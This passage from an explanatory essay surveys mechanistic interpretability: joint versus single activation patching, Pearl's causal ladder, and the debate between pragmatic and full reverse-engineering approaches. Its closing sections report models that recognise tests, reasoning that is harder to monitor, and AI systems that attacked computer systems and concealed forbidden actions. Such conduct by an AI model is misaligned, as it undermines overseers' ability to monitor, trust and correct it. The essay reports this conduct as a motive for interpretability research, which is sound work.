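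These remedies address maps that are too powerful, but they don't guarantee a unique explanation. The XOR search used no learned map and covered every combination of inputs, yet many explanations still passed. Interventions are more useful for deciding between specific candidate algorithms than for ruling out every algorithm nobody has thought of, which is much harder. For example, researchers can distinguish the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition because they lead to different predictions.

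### What single patches can distinguish

The choice of intervention also limits which rival hypotheses an experiment can distinguish. Kadu and colleagues showed that single patches can miss an interaction between two components. They also found that how much these patches miss depends on how the first component, A, feeds the second, B. They treat a hypothesis as a polynomial that predicts the logit difference from the outputs of A and B.

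As A changes, B's output follows a path, and an interaction is undetectable if it equals zero everywhere the patches reach. With a linear connection, the path is a straight line, along which a simple polynomial can be zero, so an interaction as simple as a product of the two outputs can go undetected. With a normalisation step, only terms of degree five or higher can go undetected. With a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, no polynomial interaction can, because only the zero polynomial equals zero along the whole softmax curve.

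Those results are for idealised connections. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches could in principle separate all the cubic polynomials tested, but some of the evidence was weak. In 171 of them, patching both components together made the interaction that the connection suggested more than ten times as visible, in mean square, as patching one alone.

Researchers can measure the interaction directly with four runs:

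interaction = Y(A and B changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed)

Y is the logit difference. When only A changes, B is held at its normal output. Suppose Y is 3 normally, 1 with only B changed, 2 with only A changed and 0.5 with both changed. Changing B lowers Y by 2 when A is normal but by only 1.5 when A has changed, so the interaction is 0.5.

Kadu and colleagues also tried to predict this quantity from single patches of the IOI circuit. A fitted cubic formula had a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming no interaction. Researchers who want to know how two heads combine therefore need to run the joint patches. Even a complete set of joint patches might not single out one algorithm, because two algorithms count as the same hypothesis here if they predict the same logit difference for every pair of outputs.

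### Pearl's ladder

Joshi and colleagues match claims to evidence using a ladder of causation proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three rungs, which they illustrate with a chat model's refusals:

- **Association:** do certain activations predict that the model will refuse?
- **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, where the model complied with a harmful request, what change to the activations would have made it refuse?

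Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not justify a claim on a higher one. Even counterfactual evidence supports only a claim about a single run, such as that a particular change would have caused a refusal. Extending that claim to other prompts requires a model of how the relevant variables affect one another.

A researcher can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot return a patient to the same starting point and withhold the drug. Counterfactual questions, the top rung, are still difficult to answer because the researcher must decide what else to hold fixed. If ablating a name mover head activates its backups, whether the model would have failed without that head depends on whether the backups are allowed to respond. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open problem when patching answers a counterfactual question.

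Joshi and colleagues also compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half of the claims allow a stronger reading than the evidence supports, often because of verbs such as "encodes". This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how one interprets those verbs. They blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings.

How precise an explanation must be depends on its use. A linear classifier works just as well after the coordinates of an activation are mixed linearly, because a straight boundary stays straight. Steering a concept requires separating its subspace from those of other concepts, and editing a piece of knowledge may require identifying individual coordinates. Several explanations can therefore be equally good for one purpose even if only some of them are precise enough for another.

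### A logic of inference

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw similar distinctions from the history of neuroscience. They ask researchers to treat the unit of explanation, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis, and to check whether the model uses the information the unit carries. Researchers should then distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, work out how the roles depend on one another, and look for what stays the same across conditions. The answers may lead researchers to go back and choose a different unit, and every answer depends on the method of measurement.

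In one of their examples, temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' song at once, but permanently damaging the same region causes only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other circuits, so its immediate effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does.

Another example concerns mice that plan a movement and then wait to make it. When researchers briefly silenced the planning region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. The comparison suggests that each side can maintain the plan and help restore the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown. Testing backup heads requires the same kind of experiment. Hu and colleagues give no test for when there is enough evidence for a role, so their principles are better for finding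 gaps in an argument than for confirming a mechanism.

### Prediction and control without a full mechanism

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that researchers may not need to find a single algorithm when the evidence cannot single one out. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results.

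*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. The team chooses problems that suit its skills and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 can tell that it is being tested. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the team's plan, cites this work as proof that even simple steering can reveal behaviour that more elaborate methods miss.

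Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and doubt that full reverse engineering is possible. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following individual molecules, and a large model may also be too complex to explain from its smallest parts. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp, perhaps a paragraph, would have to summarize weights that can take up terabytes, and it would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers have already used to make models more honest and harder to attack.

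This is a good argument against expecting one short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against explaining a particular behaviour. An explanation of how a model closes quotation marks does not have to cover everything else in the weights. Patterns across many neurons also leave out detail, so the point about unusual cases applies to them too.

### Why success on a test may not carry over

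Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite probes that fail on new kinds of data, steering vectors that become miscalibrated, and edited facts that revert when someone rephrases the question. The copying model in the number example likewise passed every test it was given, and its score did not indicate where it would fail.

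A proxy can also become less informative as people optimise for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* raises this concern despite supporting the pragmatic approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that measurable results will crowd out understanding. Its example is a tool that describes a model's activations in words. Researchers cannot trace a description to the part of the activation that produced it, and the description may include thoughts the model never had.

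Pragmatists can answer that researchers should test on more varied data without first identifying the mechanism. That works when researchers can anticipate and produce the relevant conditions, but less well for situations that have not yet arisen, such as a more capable model that behaves differently once it recognises a test. Knowing the mechanism helps there only if the explanation is correct beyond the tested inputs, which is the same problem of generalization. It seems reasonable to demand evidence against the rivals that would fail in the cases that matter, not against every possible rival.

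### The case for full reverse engineering

Some researchers still want to understand the whole mechanism. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that Elhage and colleagues hoped reverse engineering might reveal safety problems in future models before anyone built them. A list of current proxy tasks is unlikely to reveal such problems. A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around their uses. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, least of all before they had the theories.

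Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the goal is also closer than most researchers think. Many of them believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so they use sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. He thinks researchers misread the best-known examples of this packing, and that a neuron usually grows from one concept into related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a combination that makes sense only to someone who knows the neuron's history.

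In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. A pole is presumably the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In 2023, an automated project that he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

If these estimates are right, researchers could study neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them, which would make reverse engineering much more practical. But the percentages depend on what counts as a single function, and researchers could label most neurons clearly without knowing the algorithm that connects them. In the XOR network, every neuron in an accepted circuit had a readable function, but there were still tens of thousands of possible explanations to choose from.

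### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team also described a move away from complete explanation (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now puts more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and into describing what models do at different levels of abstraction. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable.

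Lindsey's other reasons concern the models themselves. Developers need to understand misaligned behaviour now, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will shape later models. They have relied partly on reading a model's written reasoning, but models can increasingly solve problems without writing out the steps. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

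These practical aims still require different kinds of evidence. A monitor can rely on an association that holds in new situations. To find out why a model concealed something, investigators must answer a counterfactual question, whether it would have done the same if some part of the context or of its internal state had been different. They can answer that for one incident by changing the suspected cause and rerunning the model, without a full account of its mechanisms. To say that removing the cause will prevent the next incident, they need evidence that the same mechanism would produce that incident too.
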